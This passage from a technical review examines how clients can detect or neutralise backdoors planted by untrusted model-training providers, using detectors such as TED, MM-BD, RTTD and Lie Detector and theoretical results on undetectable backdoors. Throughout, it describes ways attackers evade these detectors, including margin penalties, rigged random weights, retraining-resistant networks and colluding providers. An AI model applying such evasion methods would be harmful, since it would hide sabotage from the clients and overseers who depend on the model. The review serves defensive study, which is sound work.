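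The client may also have no images for some classes. If the model predicts one of those, TED++ uses the most likely class that has images. With 40% of the classes missing and five images for each of the others, the average fell from 0.97 to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.87 on road signs.

### What a client gains and pays

Run-time screening lets a client use a model without determining whether the provider was honest. It may also help when the provider was honest, because a natural backdoor, or one introduced by a third party's poisoned images, should also move an image from one class's neighborhood into another's. However, the tests of TED and its successors used planted backdoors.

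The main drawback is false alarms, which continue for as long as the client uses the model, even if the model is clean. If a car reads 10,000 signs and one has a trigger, TED at its default setting flags about 500 harmless signs. Mo and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which flags an image only if its score is more than four standard deviations above the average. On CIFAR-10, it caught 92.4% of triggered images and flagged 0.7% of the inputs to a clean model. At that rate, the car would still get about 70 false alarms for one real trigger. It also needs a plan for each alarm, because rejecting the image of a stop sign leaves the sign unread.

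Screening also takes time on every input. With 20 stored images for each of 43 classes and 17 layers, TED computes 14,620 distances per sign. TED++ with two images per class needs about a tenth of that, though Le and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation can become large in very deep networks. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which describes a different run-time detector, reports that screening added 3.2 seconds to 9.9 seconds of normal processing in one case. The paper calls this acceptable, but the delay would be too long in a car.

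A client without access to the model's layers can use a second network instead. *NTD* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) considers outsourced training and describes the provider as untrusted. Before hiring the provider, the client downloads a public model for a similar task and keeps the choice secret. When the provider's model labels an image "speed limit", the client uses the public model to compare the image with about three clean speed-limit signs, and rejects it if the resemblance is low. The public model can have a backdoor of its own, as long as it doesn't react to the same trigger. In a test on Chinese traffic signs that assumed the backdoor always works, the method missed 5% of triggered images when the threshold was set to reject 5% of clean ones.

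Run-time detectors for image classifiers may not work on newer systems. *IDEA* (2026) tested several on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, two well-known detectors, TeCo and IBD-PSC, caught less than 1% of triggered inputs on average. The paper's own method caught 97%.

An alarm alone is weak evidence about the provider, because clean models also produce alarms. But if the company saves the flagged images and finds several stop signs with a yellow square that the model classified as speed-limit signs, it has a trigger it can test on its own images, though still no proof of who planted the backdoor.

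## When the provider controls training and knows the detector

Every detector described so far looks for a particular trace, such as an unusually small patch, a large margin or a strange path through the layers. An attacker who knows the detector knows which trace to hide, but whether he can hide it depends largely on how much of the training he controls. Some attackers know the detector but can only add images to a dataset, while others run the whole training without considering the detector. The tests of MM-BD and TED cover all four combinations of knowledge and control.

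| The attacker | Doesn't design around the detector | Designs around the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Only poisons data | MM-BD caught 90% to 100% of backdoors with a patterned patch | TED caught as few as 44% of triggered images |
| Controls training | MM-BD caught 10 of 10 models with a warping trigger | MM-BD missed models built to evade it |

Controlling training alone did little against MM-BD, because the attackers in that test were trying to evade other detectors. Knowing one detector may not help an attacker evade another. For example, one group designed an attack with several weak triggers to defeat scanners that reconstruct a single trigger. Wang and colleagues ran MM-BD on three models with such backdoors, and it flagged all three.

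An untrusted provider controls the training and can read about detectors in the same papers as the client. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, found that about 80% of them came with source code, so a provider can run a scanner on its own model before delivery. If the scanner misses one backdoored model in ten, a provider that trains ten can expect about one to pass. MM-BD uses no data from the client, so the provider can run essentially the same scan as the client.

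The client could keep its choice of detector secret, but the provider can test against all the popular ones. Cryptographers avoid relying on this kind of secrecy. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The sign company has something like a key if its detector uses images the provider has never seen, though the provider can probably find similar images.

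### Neural Cleanse after one changed setting

Jia and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse against a provider that controls training. They planted simple patch backdoors, the kind Neural Cleanse usually finds, in ten-class image classifiers and changed one training setting so that the models learned the backdoor less strongly. At one value of that setting, five of the ten backdoored models stayed below Neural Cleanse's alarm threshold.

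The trigger was still a patch, but Neural Cleanse's assumption that the target class stands out clearly from the others no longer held. The attacker didn't have to optimize the model against Neural Cleanse, so they needed very little knowledge of how it works.

Jia and colleagues don't give attack success rates alongside this result. They count any backdoor that works more often than random guessing (10% of the time with ten classes), so some of the missed backdoors may have been weak. They conclude that existing defenses are insufficient for outsourced training, but this test covers only one scanner and one dataset.

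Other changes to training don't necessarily defeat other scanners. Wang and colleagues trained five backdoored models with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds noise. This shrank the margins of all classes, but MM-BD still detected all five. The models' clean accuracy was only 58%, which would have made them hard to sell.

### MM-BD against an attacker who knows it

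MM-BD raises an alarm when one class has a far larger maximum margin than the rest. Wang and colleagues' own adaptive attack assumes an attacker with full control of training and full knowledge of the detector. The attacker trains a backdoored model further, with a penalty on the target class's margin. With a strong enough penalty, MM-BD no longer detected the backdoor. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting drop in attack success and clean accuracy as moderate.

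A stronger version of the attack also enlarges the margins of the other classes. The resulting model had a 96.0% attack success rate and 88.8% clean accuracy. Its p-value was 0.34, far above the 0.05 threshold below which the detector raises an alarm.

Wang and colleagues argue that such evasion takes a lot of computation. Normal training took 35 minutes for 60 passes through the data. One pass of the simpler attack took 62 minutes, and one pass of the stronger attack took 642, because the attacker has to compute a maximum margin for all ten classes. At the same time per class, the stronger attack would take about 46 hours per pass for the sign company's 43 classes.

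These training times would deter a hobbyist more than a training provider. One extra pass was enough for the simpler attack, for a total of 97 minutes, less than three times the normal training time. If one pass is also enough for the stronger attack, that attack would take about 11 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The client hired the provider for its ample computing power, so an overnight run is a small obstacle.

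Lost accuracy may be a bigger problem for the attacker. A comparable clean model scored about 91.4%, so the stronger attack lowered accuracy by between two and three points. A similar loss would take the sign company's model from 97.0% to about 94.3%, below the 95% target. A strict target makes this kind of evasion harder, but the client has to know what accuracy honest training can reach.

Repair may still work against a backdoor that evades detection. Wang and colleagues' repair method caps the activity of each neuron. When they applied it to the models from the simpler attack, the attack's average success rate fell to 2.3%, and average clean accuracy after the repair was 85.8%. They report no repair results for the stronger attack. A client could apply the method to every model it buys, whether or not a scan flags it, but would lose some accuracy on models without backdoors too.

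A provider that knows the detector can also cause a false alarm. Wang and colleagues trained a clean model with an extra term that enlarged the margin of one class. The model had a normal accuracy of 91.4%, but MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. A dishonest provider might do this to make the client stop trusting the scanner.

### How often researchers test adaptive attackers

Of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% work on a finished model and 33% work during training. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, with around 55% doing so at AI conferences and roughly 67% at security conferences. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses against adaptive attackers, which contradicts their own count.

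The 58% figure doesn't show how demanding the tests were. An adaptive attacker may control the whole training run, as in the MM-BD experiment, or only poison data, as in TED-LaST. A defense may also pass because its designers didn't think of a good attack. TED, for example, withstood its designers' three penalties far better than later data-poisoning attacks.

The test data are another weakness. According to the review, 73% of the defenses were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images. The review's conclusion states that these defenses were evaluated "only" on those two, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that most papers use three datasets. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes.

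Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with 15 defenses and five common attacks. On ImageNet-1K, only one defense cut attack success to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The others left the backdoor working or ruined the model. The successful defense filters the data before training, so it can't stop a provider from adding poisoned images afterwards. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some defenses look worse than they are.

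They also ran three model scanners, including Neural Cleanse, on smaller datasets. The scanners found successful backdoors that used simple patches but missed successful ones from a clean-label attack. These experiments used standard attacks, not ones tailored to each defense, so a provider that knows the client's detector could do better.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Experiments can't rule out a better detector or a better attack. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore used cryptography to ask whether a provider can plant a backdoor that no practical test will ever find.

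Their definition compares two ways of training a classifier that answers −1 or 1. The honest algorithm, Train, returns a classifier h. The dishonest one, Backdoor, returns a classifier h′ and a secret key. A further algorithm, Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

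|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

Here n is the problem size, and the right-hand side stands for a negligible quantity. This is the computational indistinguishability that cryptographers use to define secure protocols.

If a scanner flags 7% of honest models, it must also flag almost exactly 7% of models with an undetectable backdoor. An alarm therefore gives the client almost no information about whether the provider inserted such a backdoor.

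Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in three settings, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard.

| Construction | Models covered | What the detector can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Only the model's answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units and random hidden weights | Everything, including weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
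| Random ReLU features | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random hidden weights | Everything, including weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points, and they underlie much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

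Digital signatures let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key, but only the holder can sign. In the first construction, the network contains a signature check that overrides the normal classifier's output when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

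The proof doesn't show that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the network, and a client that outsources training can read it because it receives the weights. A client that fixed the architecture might also notice the added parts.

**Random Fourier features** are more worrying for such a client. In this method, the hidden weights are random numbers that never change, and training adjusts only the output layer. The classifier is

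h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and the wᵢ come from training. The dishonest provider draws the random numbers from a special distribution that nobody can efficiently tell apart from the correct one. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine. If three weighted terms were 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, their sum changes from 0.6 to −0.6, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

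The provider uses the client's data and runs the agreed algorithm, deviating only in how it picks its random numbers. Cryptographers call this a semi-malicious party. An audit of the data and the training steps would find nothing wrong unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. A weakness of the backdoor is that anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key, and then use it on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who sees the weights.

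### What the proofs leave open for deep networks

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. This is reasonable as advice, but their strongest theorems cover only networks with a single hidden layer of fixed random weights. The sign company's network has many layers, and training changes all of them. It also starts from random weights, but whether a backdoor planted in those weights can survive training is an open question. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept.

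The theorems also describe what happens as n grows, not how large a real network must be before detection becomes impractical. They don't apply to ordinary backdoors like the yellow square, which scanners often find. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data alone can produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical tests are good at finding the effects of poisoning.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that training the returned model a little further can fail completely to remove a hidden backdoor. Any neural network can be converted into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. The converted network has one more layer, which a client that checks the architecture would notice. A client would also have reason to be suspicious if further training changed none of the weights.

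### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection is impossible, a client can still try to make the backdoor useless. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a method that averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of each input. Suppose the trigger shifts an image by a distance of 1, while the noise typically shifts it by 10. The noisy copies of the original and of the triggered image then cover almost the same range of images, so the model's average outputs for the two are nearly equal. This is true for any weights, so the client doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor.

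The averaged model stays accurate if the correct answers change smoothly between similar inputs. More noise protects against larger triggers but lowers accuracy, and the client has to choose the level without knowing the trigger's size. A provider that knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. In an extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would also make the model useless on clean images. For the sign company, the method works better against faint changes spread over an image than against a bright yellow square, which changes a few pixels a lot.

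In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) mentions later work by Goldwasser and others (2025) on "oblivious" defenses, which also remove backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko sees these defenses as the natural choice for a defender who can't obtain representative examples of the trigger.

### When a defense is possible in principle

Kaneko also summarizes a theoretical result that Christiano and colleagues published in 2025. In their model, the attacker chooses a backdoored function from some class, and the defender has to recognize a triggered input when it arrives. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defense exists. For the class of all circuits of reasonable size, none exists, provided that programs can be scrambled in a certain way that hides how they work. Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so the negative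 result is a concern whenever a provider can write the weights directly.

In a related construction from 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. According to Kaneko, the aim was a backdoor that a defender can't activate even with full access to the weights. This differs from hiding the backdoor's existence, so the work doesn't extend the undetectability proofs to ordinary deep networks.

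Kaneko's own result favors the defender but applies only to some attackers. Every backdoor has a rule V that determines which inputs are triggers, with V(x) = 1 for a trigger and 0 otherwise. The result assumes that the model gets information about V only from the labels of its training examples, and that those examples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will be used. If the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned V from labeled examples, so a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn V by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't use labels to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

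The defender's copy is as accurate as the backdoor itself. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the copy's error rate is

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0]

With 10% of triggers missed, 2% false activations and equal numbers of both kinds of input, the error rate is 6%.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing gives 50%.

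| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 numbers combined | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacked models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their own training examples, but they had memorized those examples and didn't generalize to new lists. So although the defender couldn't learn the rule, the attacker didn't have a working backdoor.

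The result is of limited help to the sign company. Before an attack, the company has no labeled examples of the trigger, although a run-time detector might collect some later. A trigger-reconstruction method can sometimes supply them. In another of Kaneko's experiments, where the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the text, reconstructed examples were enough for sets of up to eight strings but mostly not for ten. The company would also need the computing power to repeat the training, which it lacked in the first place.

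More importantly, besides changing labels, a provider can choose the random numbers, write the weights directly or optimize the training images for a secret key. Kaneko's proof covers none of these. A client can remove the first option by supplying the random numbers itself, but only if it can verify that the provider used them.

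## Comparing models from several providers: RTTD and Lie Detector

A client can't watch a provider train a model, but it can pay other providers to do the same work and compare the results. Software engineers use a similar method, called differential testing, to find bugs. They give the same input to several programs that should do the same thing and investigate any program whose output differs from the rest.

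Two backdoor detectors from 2025 apply this idea to outsourced training. Jia and colleagues designed RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect) for providers they call malicious. *Lie Detector* calls its providers "semi-honest", although these providers also plant backdoors.

### What RTTD assumes

In RTTD's threat model, a provider can use any training data and change the training procedure however it likes. The client's protection is its access to n providers, at least a share r of which are honest. The malicious providers don't collude, and no two use the same backdoor or the same training settings.

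In return, RTTD needs no assumption about the trigger. Neural Cleanse assumes a small patch and MM-BD assumes a large margin, but RTTD assumes only that learning a backdoor along with the main task changes a model differently from learning the main task alone.

### From repeated training to an alarm

RTTD works in five steps.

1. The client divides the training run into sub-runs of k steps each, where a step is one adjustment of the weights using a small batch of images. One provider, the primary, carries out all the sub-runs and returns the weights after each.
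2. The client picks m sub-runs to repeat. For each of these, it sends the starting weights to the other n − 1 providers, which carry out the same k steps.
3. The client measures the distance between every pair of the n returned models.
4. It finds the group of distances that vary least and treats them as the distances between honest models.
5. It tests whether the primary's distances to the other models fit that group.

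Even honest providers return slightly different weights, because training is partly random. Short sub-runs keep these differences small. Sub-runs of a single step (k = 1) would almost eliminate them, but the client would have to exchange weights with its providers after every step. Jia and colleagues used sub-runs of about five passes through the data.

The client could compare the weights directly, but a malicious provider can defeat this by lowering the learning rate, which keeps its weights close to the starting weights whatever it teaches the model. RTTD therefore uses Zest, a method that compares models by their behavior. Zest hides random parts of a reference image, records how the model's outputs change, and calculates how much each part affects them. The results for all reference images form the model's signature, and Zest measures the distance between two models' signatures.

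Suppose the sign company uses four providers, A to D, and three of them are honest. These are the (invented) distances between their models:

| A–B | A–C | B–C | A–D | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Three honest providers form three pairs, so the company looks for the three distances that vary least, which are 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. An honest primary should have two distances in that range, one to each of the other honest providers. Provider A has 0.10 and 0.12. Provider D's two smallest distances are 0.38 and 0.45, so D looks malicious.

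The honest group contains rn(rn − 1)/2 distances, and an honest primary should have rn − 1 distances that fit this group. RTTD checks the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates the probability (p-value) of seeing a difference at least this large between two sets of numbers drawn from the same distribution. It raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.01.

This test could never flag D. It compares two distances with three others, and in two of the ten ways to choose two numbers out of five, the pair lies entirely above or entirely below the rest. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/10, the value Jia and colleagues observed for backdoored models when they used five providers. They found that RTTD needs about six honest providers to be right more than 95% of the time, and that this number hardly depends on how many providers there are in total. With 22 providers, 16 could be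 malicious, as long as they all cheat differently.

For smaller groups, Jia and colleagues replaced the test with a simpler outlier rule. It made no mistakes in their experiment, but they concede that its threshold is arbitrary and might not suit other settings.

### What RTTD caught

The main experiments used 16 simulated providers. Eight were honest, and the other eight each planted a different backdoor, from a white square in the corner to triggers that a second network generates. Over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, RTTD correctly classified 239 of 240 providers (99.6%).

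According to the paper's abstract, RTTD identified 99.6% of malicious providers, but the results table shows that it identified all 120. Its only error was flagging one honest provider as malicious.

That error came from an early stage of training, when honest models still differ a lot. One false accusation in 120 is a low rate for a single check, but a client may repeat many sub-runs, and a client who ran ten checks at that rate would accuse about 8% of honest providers at least once. An alarm threshold of 0.001 would have avoided the error without missing a backdoor, though such a threshold is easy to find once the answers are known.

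The backdoors didn't have to be strong to be detected. Jia and colleagues weakened some of them until they worked only slightly more often than chance, so that clean accuracy wouldn't reveal them. For one attack, they also varied the success rate and found that models with weaker backdoors were no closer to the honest models. MM-BD, by contrast, had trouble detecting weak backdoors.

In a smaller test with a language model that sorts news articles by topic, RTTD correctly classified all five providers, two of which were malicious. But the Zest distance works only on classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable distance for models that generate text. RTTD also works only if honest models end up close together. When Jia and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, the honest models spread out and RTTD could no longer identify them reliably. The client chooses the learning rate,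 so it can usually avoid this problem.

RTTD detects deviation from the agreed training, not backdoors as such, and the client can't avoid this limitation. If a stranger poisoned the sign company's images, all the honest providers will learn the same backdoor and their models will agree. Each check also covers only the sub-run it repeats. In some runs, Jia and colleagues started from a model that already had a backdoor, and RTTD correctly didn't flag the honest providers that continued its training.

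### Providers that know about RTTD

Jia and colleagues also tested providers that know how the detector works. The provider first trains a clean model as instructed. Zest compares models on partly hidden images, so the provider then trains its backdoored model to give the same answers as the clean one on such images.

This reduced the distance to the honest models, but never enough to bring it within the range of distances between honest models. Knowing the exact reference images rather than guessing similar ones made little difference. The provider has to match the clean model's answers on many altered versions of every reference image, and using more versions made the training harder.

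The result is encouraging, but the attacks came from RTTD's own designers, and better ones may follow, as they did for TED.

### The chance of checking a cheat

Comparing models helps only if the client repeats a sub-run in which the provider cheated. Jia and colleagues consider the worst case, a provider that can plant a backdoor in a single step. The client then repeats that step with probability m·k/T, the share of all T training steps that the client repeats.

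Most backdoors take longer to plant. Suppose the sign company's training consists of 200 sub-runs, and the company repeats each one with a probability of 10%. The provider adds images with yellow squares in 20 of the sub-runs. The chance that the company repeats none of those 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so it checks at least one of them with a probability of about 0.88. In general, the probability is

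1 − (1 − q)^c

where q is the chance of repeating any given sub-run and c is the number of sub-runs in which the provider cheats. If the comparison itself notices only half of the cheating, q falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the result falls from 0.88 to 0.64.

The calculation assumes that the provider can't predict which sub-runs the client will repeat. The client can ensure this by choosing only after the primary has returned its weights, since the client still has the weights from the start of the sub-run and can repeat the sub-run from them.

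A provider has reason to cheat in as few sub-runs as possible. However, networks tend to forget a backdoor when later training doesn't reinforce it, and Jia and colleagues confirmed this for backdoors planted only at the beginning. Cheating at the end of training works better, but they point out that the primary doesn't know how many sub-runs there will be, and a cautious client could also repeat the last few every time.

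In covert security terms, random checks raise the deterrence factor ε, which is close to zero in the ordinary exchange between client and provider. With random checks, ε is about 0.88 if a working backdoor takes 20 sub-runs, but only 0.1 if it takes one. To deter a provider that cares only about average profit, the loss from exposure must be at least 0.14 times the gain from undetected cheating in the first case and 9 times in the second. A client that doesn't know how quickly its provider can plant a backdoor can count only on the lower ε.

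Even so, RTTD doesn't meet Aumann and Lindell's definition of covert security. Its detection rate was measured in experiments with particular attacks and isn't guaranteed against every strategy, and one false accusation in 120 isn't negligible.

The checks require m·k·(n − 1) extra training steps. If seven other providers repeat 10% of the run, the client pays for 70% more training. It also has to compare the models itself and give its images to eight companies instead of one. A client worried about confidentiality may object more to sharing its data than to the added expense.

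### When providers collude

RTTD identifies honest providers by their agreement, so it can fail if the malicious ones agree more closely. If eight of 16 providers return the same backdoored model, the distances between those eight models are all zero. RTTD would then classify those eight providers as honest and the honest providers as malicious. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that RTTD could make many errors when colluding providers are at least as numerous as honest ones.

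Two attackers could produce similar backdoors without communicating, for instance if both used the same public attack code with its default trigger. RTTD therefore has to assume that the attackers' backdoors are not identical, as well as that the attackers do not collude. Private training with two servers also assumes non-collusion, but because collusion would expose the client's images, whereas in RTTD it can reverse the verdict.

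A client with only three providers may have to give up the assumption. If two of them are honest, there is only one distance between honest models, which isn't enough to form a group. Jia and colleagues suggest asking each provider to train the same sub-run five times, as if there were 15 providers. They tested this with a malicious provider that returns the same backdoored model all five times. RTTD still detected it because ten of the 15 models were honest, but they warn that a provider that expects the repeated requests may be able to exploit them.

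### Testing a provider before hiring it

A client could also run RTTD before the real job by sending candidate providers an artificial dataset and comparing their models. It would then hire a provider that passes. Jia and colleagues note that this works only if a provider that was honest in the test stays honest afterwards.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to an authority that poses as a customer. The authority has the provider train a model on a known dataset, then compares the result with a small pool of clean and poisoned models that the authority trained on its own trusted machines. This method doesn't need several honest providers, but the sign company couldn't use it alone because it has no machines to train the pool on.

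The method looks for semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural kind of input from outside the training data instead of an added pattern. Berta and colleagues also tested a provider that adapts its attack to avoid detection. Their most reliable method was to ask the provider for adversarial training, that is, training on images altered to fool the model.

### Lie Detector and its two providers

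*Lie Detector* needs only two providers, and each of them trains the complete model.

| | RTTD | Lie Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Term for the provider | Malicious | "Semi-honest" |
| Providers needed | Three or more, with about six honest for the standard test | Two |
| Work that the client pays for twice or more | Selected sub-runs | The whole training run |
| Evidence of a backdoor | One model is an outlier | A trigger that separates the models and weakens with retraining |
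| Provider that knows the detector | Tested | Excluded by assumption |

In the paper's threat model, the providers may plant backdoors by poisoning the training data or editing the weights, but they "will not actively interfere with the detection process itself". They may know everything about the architecture and training process, but they don't know how the client will test the models.

The paper compares the client to a police officer who questions two suspects, the providers, separately. If one of them lies, their stories should differ somewhere. For models, the difference appears on images with the trigger. The client doesn't have a trigger, so it has to search for one.

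### Searching for a trigger with two models

Like Neural Cleanse, the method looks for a mask m and a pattern p that it can apply to clean images. It scores each candidate trigger with the formula

L(m, p) = α·L_CKA + β·L_OD + λ·(‖m‖₁ + ‖p‖₁)

where α, β and λ set the importance of each part. The last part adds up the sizes of all the entries in the mask and the pattern, which favors small triggers. L_OD, the output loss, measures how strongly the trigger pulls the suspect model's output toward the attacker's target. In a classifier, the target is a class. In a model that writes text, it is a piece of text.

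L_CKA is 1 minus the centered kernel alignment (CKA) of the two models, a measure of how similarly they represent the same images. To calculate CKA, the client runs n images through both models and records the activations at one layer. For each model, it builds an n-by-n table K that states how alike each pair of images looks to that model, after subtracting the averages. Then

CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √( tr(K₁K₁) · tr(K₂K₂) )

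where tr(K₁K₂) multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The value is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. Both tables are n by n, so the two models can have different architectures.

With a single neuron per model, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. Suppose three images produce activations of 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 10, 20 and 30 in the other. The two models space the images the same way, so CKA is 1. If the second model produces 10, 10 and 40 instead, it no longer distinguishes the first two images, and CKA falls to 0.75.

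A trigger should have a similar effect. A clean model still classifies a stop sign and a no-entry sign correctly when they carry the yellow square, while a backdoored model classifies both as speed-limit signs. The search therefore looks for a trigger that makes CKA low. The formula in the preprint has the wrong sign, because minimizing L_CKA would make the models more alike, while the goal stated in the text is to make them as different as possible.

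The effect is strong in the deeper layers. In an image classifier, CKA at the first layer was 0.97 for clean models and 0.95 with a backdoor. At the fourth layer, the figures were 0.87 and 0.43, so the method uses the fourth layer.

If both providers plant the same backdoor, their models will also agree on triggered images, and CKA will not detect the backdoor. A search using the output loss might still find the trigger, but without the advantage of a second model. The preprint lists two backdoored models as a possible outcome and calls the providers "independent", but its results tables don't show that case separately.

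### The fine-tuning test

The search can also find a natural trigger that nobody planted. When two models disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one has the backdoor. In the preprint's tests, the search by itself wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models.

The client therefore trains both models a little further on 10% of its clean data and measures how often the trigger works before and after. It flags a model f, whose retrained version is f′, if

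ASR(f) − ASR(f′) > 0.2

where ASR is the attack success rate. Suppose the company finds a trigger that works on 95% of images before retraining and 40% afterwards. The drop is 55 points, so the company flags the model. If another trigger falls only from 80% to 75%, the company treats it as an ordinary weakness. With this test added, the false alarms disappeared in all six combinations of model and attack, and the detection rates didn't change.

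The rule relies on planted backdoors being fragile, and many are. But it clears any model whose trigger survives retraining, and a provider can try to build such a backdoor. Further training doesn't change Goldwasser and colleagues' converted network, so its trigger's success rate wouldn't fall and the network would pass.

The rule is also better suited to establishing a provider's guilt than to protecting the model's users. A trigger that still makes a car misread 75% of stop signs after retraining is dangerous, even if the provider didn't plant it.

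### How Lie Detector compared with other scanners

The preprint compares the method with several others, including TED, MM-BD and DECREE. Each cell below shows the detection rate for backdoored models, followed by the share of clean models wrongly flagged. The first two rows are for image classifiers. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions, and LLaVA is a language model that also accepts images as input.

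| Model and attack | TED | MM-BD | DECREE | Lie Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, small patch | 92.5% / 5% | 95% / 0% | 97.5% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Classifier, invisible trigger that differs for each image | 90% / 10% | 95% / 5% | 92.5% / 10% | 97.5% / 5% |
| CLIP, small patch | 60% / 15% | 67.5% / 10% | 72.5% / 10% | 95% / 0% |
| CLIP, attack designed for CLIP | 37.5% / 30% | 42.5% / 30% | 45% / 20% | 90% / 5% |
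| LLaVA, TrojanVLM attack | 10% / 50% | 15% / 45% | 60% / 40% | 95% / 5% |
| LLaVA, Shadowcast attack | 10% / 50% | 15% / 50% | 60% / 45% | 92.5% / 0% |

Lie Detector is only slightly better than the alternatives on classifiers. Its lead is large on CLIP and LLaVA, but some of the competing methods were not designed for these models. TED screens individual inputs to a classifier, so using it here required turning it into a test of whole models and then adapting it to a language model. MM-BD compares the margins of classes, which LLaVA does not have. The preprint mentions only "modest modifications" to these methods.

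TED's results on LLaVA suggest that the modifications didn't work. It flagged half of the clean models but only a tenth of the backdoored ones, which is worse than random guessing. These results show little about TED or about how well the backdoors were hidden.

DECREE's results on CLIP are harder to dismiss, because DECREE was designed for image encoders and CLIP contains one. In the paper that introduced it, DECREE found nearly all the backdoored encoders. The attack designed for CLIP is newer than DECREE, which may explain the 45% result on that attack but not the 72.5% result on a simple patch.

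SEER, a scanner built for models that combine images and text, is a fairer comparison. It detected 80% to 85% of the backdoors in LLaVA, which makes it hard to accept the preprint's claim that Lie Detector is the first method to detect backdoors in such models effectively. Lie Detector detected an average of 91.9% on LLaVA, compared with 81.3% for SEER. On CLIP, Lie Detector averaged 95.0% and SEER 93.3%. Lie Detector should have some advantage because it had a second model to compare with, while the other methods are designed to examine one model at a time.

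### Where 77.5% comes from

Some of the reported rates don't fit the number of models. For CLIP and LLaVA, the preprint tested 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per attack, so detection rates should be multiples of 10%, but it reports 77.5% for TED on one CLIP attack.

The reported rates also don't match the share of correct verdicts on all 20 models. That share would change in steps of 5 points, so it could not be 77.5%. On LLaVA, TED correctly passed half of the 10 clean models, so it was right about at least five of the 20, or 25%, but its score is 10%.

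The scores are most likely averages over several runs. Four runs with 10 models each would give steps of 2.5 points. The preprint's main text doesn't say this, and its reference to the definition of the measures appears only as question marks. One of DECREE's scores is 87%, which fits none of these explanations and is probably a misprint for 87.5%.

The oddity matters for the small differences in the table but not the large ones. Lie Detector's average lead over SEER on CLIP is 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the 10 points that one model represents in a group of 10.

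### Problems in the threat model

*Lie Detector* states that the client "has no access to the training data or process". But the client supplies the clean dataset, uses about 1,000 samples from it in the trigger search, and retrains both models on 10% of it. These are compatible if "the training data" means the data the provider actually used, including any poisoned images. The sign company, for example, has its own 50,000 images but can't see what the provider did with them. It would be clearer to write that the client has the agreed data but can't verify how the provider uses it.

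The method's robustness to adaptive attacks is unknown. The preprint assumes that the provider doesn't know the detector and says this "ensures" robustness against such attacks, but the assumption only excludes them from the threat model.

A provider that knew the method could make its backdoor resist retraining, or agree on a common backdoor with the other provider. It could also train its model to keep CKA high on triggered images, much as Jia and colleagues' adaptive provider imitated a clean model. Jia and colleagues tried CKA as one of the distances in RTTD, and it worked against ordinary attackers, but they didn't find an adaptive attack to test it with.

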